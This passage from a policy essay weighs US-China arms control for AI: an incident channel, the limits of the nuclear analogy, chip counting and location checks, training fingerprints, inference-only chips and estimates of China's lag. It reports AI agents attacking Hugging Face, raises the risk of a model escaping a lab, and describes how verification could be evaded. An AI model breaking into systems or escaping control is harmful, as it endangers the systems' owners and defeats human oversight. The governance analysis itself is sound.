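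The incident channel is the most practical part of the agreement, and it resembles the hotline of 1963. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one warns the other, and probably assign technical staff. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. OpenAI took until 20 July to realise that its own agents were behind the Hugging Face attack, so even an honest government might not know for days that it had an incident to report.

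Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results may be close to the most that current U.S.-China relations allow (also reported by VOA). China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, so it has a reason to keep going. The November chip rules have also angered Beijing, which threatened to retaliate (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

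### How far the nuclear comparison goes

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival states could restrain each other by threat, as nuclear powers do. They think a state that saw a rival about to gain control of superintelligent AI would sabotage the project by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, and expect the threat to deter any state from seeking such dominance.

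Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an unmistakable event, such as the destruction of a city. Sabotage of a rival's AI project would have to come before the dangerous system existed, at a point nobody can identify with confidence. A government might wait too long or attack a harmless project, and it could not rule out that the rival had kept a copy of the model elsewhere. The threat of sabotage may still discourage rivals from openly rushing to build superintelligence, but it is less stable than nuclear deterrence.

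The non-use of nuclear weapons is also the wrong precedent for AI. Governments built tens of thousands of warheads and then refrained from firing them, whereas companies train AI models to be used, and customers pay to use them. Limits on training are closer to the test bans and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where inspectors had something physical to look for. The next table compares what inspectors would look for in AI.

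| | Can people copy it? | What outsiders can check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | No | Weight, samples, traces on surfaces | Secret plants |
| Advanced AI chips | No, and few factories can make them | Production, sales, location | Smuggling, older chips |
| Data centres | No | Satellite images, power use | What the computers are doing |
| Model weights | Yes | Very little | One stolen copy is enough |
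| Ideas | Yes | Almost nothing | Papers, conversations, staff who change jobs |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive, while the chips that trained it fill a building. So the comparison with nuclear material is fairly good for the chips but poor for the weights. Inspectors might be able to limit who trains the next generation of models, but they could hardly recall a model whose weights had leaked.

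### Counting chips

The computing power that goes into training is

operations = chips × speed × share of capacity used × time.

The threshold in Amodei's June proposal is 10²⁵ operations. A developer with 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach it in about 30 days (2.6 million seconds) by using 40% of their capacity.

Suppose the world had ten million such chips and inspectors could account for 99% of them. The missing 100,000 could complete a training run at the threshold in three days. A run a hundred times larger would take them about ten months, and a secret site with that many chips would need a large power supply throughout. Chip counts are therefore much better at ruling out the largest runs than moderate ones.

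A treaty that covered only the largest training runs would be enough if only those runs were dangerous, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less computing power. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued for four years, a developer could match the original model with one sixty-fourth of the computing power. SALT I had a similar weakness, because it limited launchers while both sides put more warheads on each missile. A treaty on chips would need a threshold that its members could lower without renegotiating the treaty, much as the ozone treaty let its members tighten limits on chemicals already on its list.

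### Checking what the chips do

Chips can help verify their own location. In a 2024 proposal by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, a trusted server sends a chip a request that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away but can't make it seem nearer. The method fails if somebody extracts the secret key the chip uses to reply. Amodei supports the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require location checks for exported chips.

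To find out what the chips are working on, Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after an earlier AI model:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the weights it is training.
2. The developer keeps a record of how it trained each model.
3. Inspectors take a random sample of chips and read their fingerprints.
4. The developer shows that its records account for those fingerprints and that the training obeyed the rules.

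If 1% of the chips were used for a forbidden model, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Inspectors also learn nothing useful about the model itself from a fingerprint, which matters to companies that fear spies among the inspectors. But inspectors can only sample chips they know about. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem in Iraq, where the declared material was in order but the government hid other nuclear work.

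Another idea is the inference-only chip, which can run a finished model but can't train a new one. Governments could then limit training without shutting down the services people already use. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so a manufacturer could make such a chip by allowing fast connections only within small groups. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND suggested this in 2024 for chips sold abroad.

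Newer training methods weaken the distinction between running a model and training it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Making the attempts only requires running the model, so anyone cheating could do that on inference-only chips and save their unrestricted chips for the adjustments. A determined government could also try to alter the inference-only chips, and unrestricted chips already in use would keep working until they wore out.

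These methods would work best if both countries used chips from the same few makers, but American policy is making that less likely. Bessent says that Chinese companies are ordering few of the American chips they can still buy with a licence, because China is trying to build its own. Export controls may keep China behind, but they also reduce the number of chips in China that the United States could check. An agreement would then need Chinese manufacturers to add the same features, and each side would want to examine the other's designs.

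### The case for being able to stop

Most of this equipment does not exist yet, and governments would have to start work on it before they knew whether they would need it. In *Paths and Waystations in AI Safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a reason to do so. He names three abilities that would help people handle advanced AI: making progress in safety research, judging risks accurately, and restraining development when safety requires it. Without the ability to restrain development, people could learn that the next system was dangerous and still be unable to avoid building it.

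Governments can develop the ability to stop AI development without committing to stop it. If alignment turned out to be easy, they would have paid for inspectors and special chips that they rarely used. If it were hard, they would have a way to get the time that Hassabis said researchers needed. The 1963 test ban was completed quickly, and diplomats already had a draft of it, which supports preparing early.

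Restraint has drawbacks even when it works. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and a long halt to AI might delay many such cures. A body with the power to stop anyone from training a model could abuse that power, for example by holding back a government's critics and exempting its army. Chips and ideas would accumulate during a halt, so progress might be unusually fast afterward.

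The most common objection to holding back is that rivals would overtake whoever did. A country that stopped alone would eventually be overtaken. How soon depends on how far ahead it is and how much its rivals rely on copying it.

### What would happen if only the United States slowed down

A December 2026 estimate in the newsletter ChinaTalk starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Much of China's progress comes from what the article calls drafting, after the way a cyclist saves effort by riding behind another. Chinese companies train models on the answers of American ones (distillation), copy proven techniques, buy training data once it is cheaper, and sometimes steal secrets.

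The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that distillation reduces that lead by about half, or 6.5 months, though the evidence for this is thin. On that estimate, China would be 13 or 14 months behind without distillation.

A simple extension of these figures gives an estimate of what might happen if American companies gave up part of their computing power. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so if it corresponds to 13 months, each doubling corresponds to 3.25 months.

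| American advantage in computing power | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting wins back half | Lead if drafting is always worth 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times (now) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.75 months | about 5 months | 3.25 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | none |

American companies could apparently halve their computing power and stay ahead, but whether they could give up three-quarters of it depends on how followers benefit from copying the leader. Half is the more natural assumption, because there is less to copy from a leader who is barely ahead. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that limits on computing power, or on the use of AI in AI research, would cut the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Limits on automated research may be riskier. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because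 of AI, and a Chinese company that kept automating would gain an advantage that chip counts don't measure.

ChinaTalk also considers a rule requiring companies to wait longer before releasing finished models. If American companies waited an extra six months, Chinese companies would get new models to learn from roughly six months later, so the gap between them might stay the same. But developers could still use the unreleased models internally, so the rule would do little about the risk of a model escaping from the laboratory.

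AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* agrees that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from or steal. But this copying may already be declining. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers (developers who train their own models on its models' outputs) collect by 90–99%, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the defences keep working, an American slowdown would slow China less, but the American lead should also be larger to begin with.

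These estimates weaken the claim that any American slowdown would give China the lead. But they also suggest that if American companies stopped completely, Chinese companies would catch up in somewhere between six months and a little over a year. Regulators and safety researchers may need several years, which the United States can get only if China holds back too.

### Which conditions AI meets

The eight conditions from the four historical cases give a mixed result for AI.

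| Condition | Does AI meet it? | Could that change? |
|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Partly, through break-ins but no disaster | Yes, perhaps too late |
| Agreed science | No, specialists dispute the risk of losing control | Yes, with better tests and joint assessments |
| Affordable substitute or tool | No proven method of alignment | Unknown |
| Few decisive actors | Yes | Yes, for the worse as training gets cheaper |
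| Verification | No | Yes, for chips and large data centres |
| Aligned interests of main powers | Only in avoiding accidents and loss of control | Yes, if both governments come to fear AI more than each other |
| Tolerable failures along the way | So far | Yes, for the worse as systems become more capable |
| Lasting institution | No, only a new dialogue and an incident channel | Yes, over several years |

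AI already has one of the advantages that helped the Montreal Protocol, since only a small number of companies would have to change what they do. But it lacks the cheap substitutes that made CFCs easy to give up, and no country yet loses trade by staying out of an AI agreement. The United States and its allies could make access to chips depend on joining an agreement, as the protocol did with trade in CFCs, but they currently deny China the best chips whether or not it cooperates.

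The number of AI developers may not stay small, because training costs are falling, and inspectors would find it much harder to watch hundreds of developers than a dozen. Verification will also take years to build. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes an incident channel and an exchange of testing methods. Both require less trust than a limit on training, so the two governments could start with them while engineers work on chip-based verification. The nuclear powers also began with small steps, but they didn't sign their first limits on missiles until nine years after they set up the hotline.
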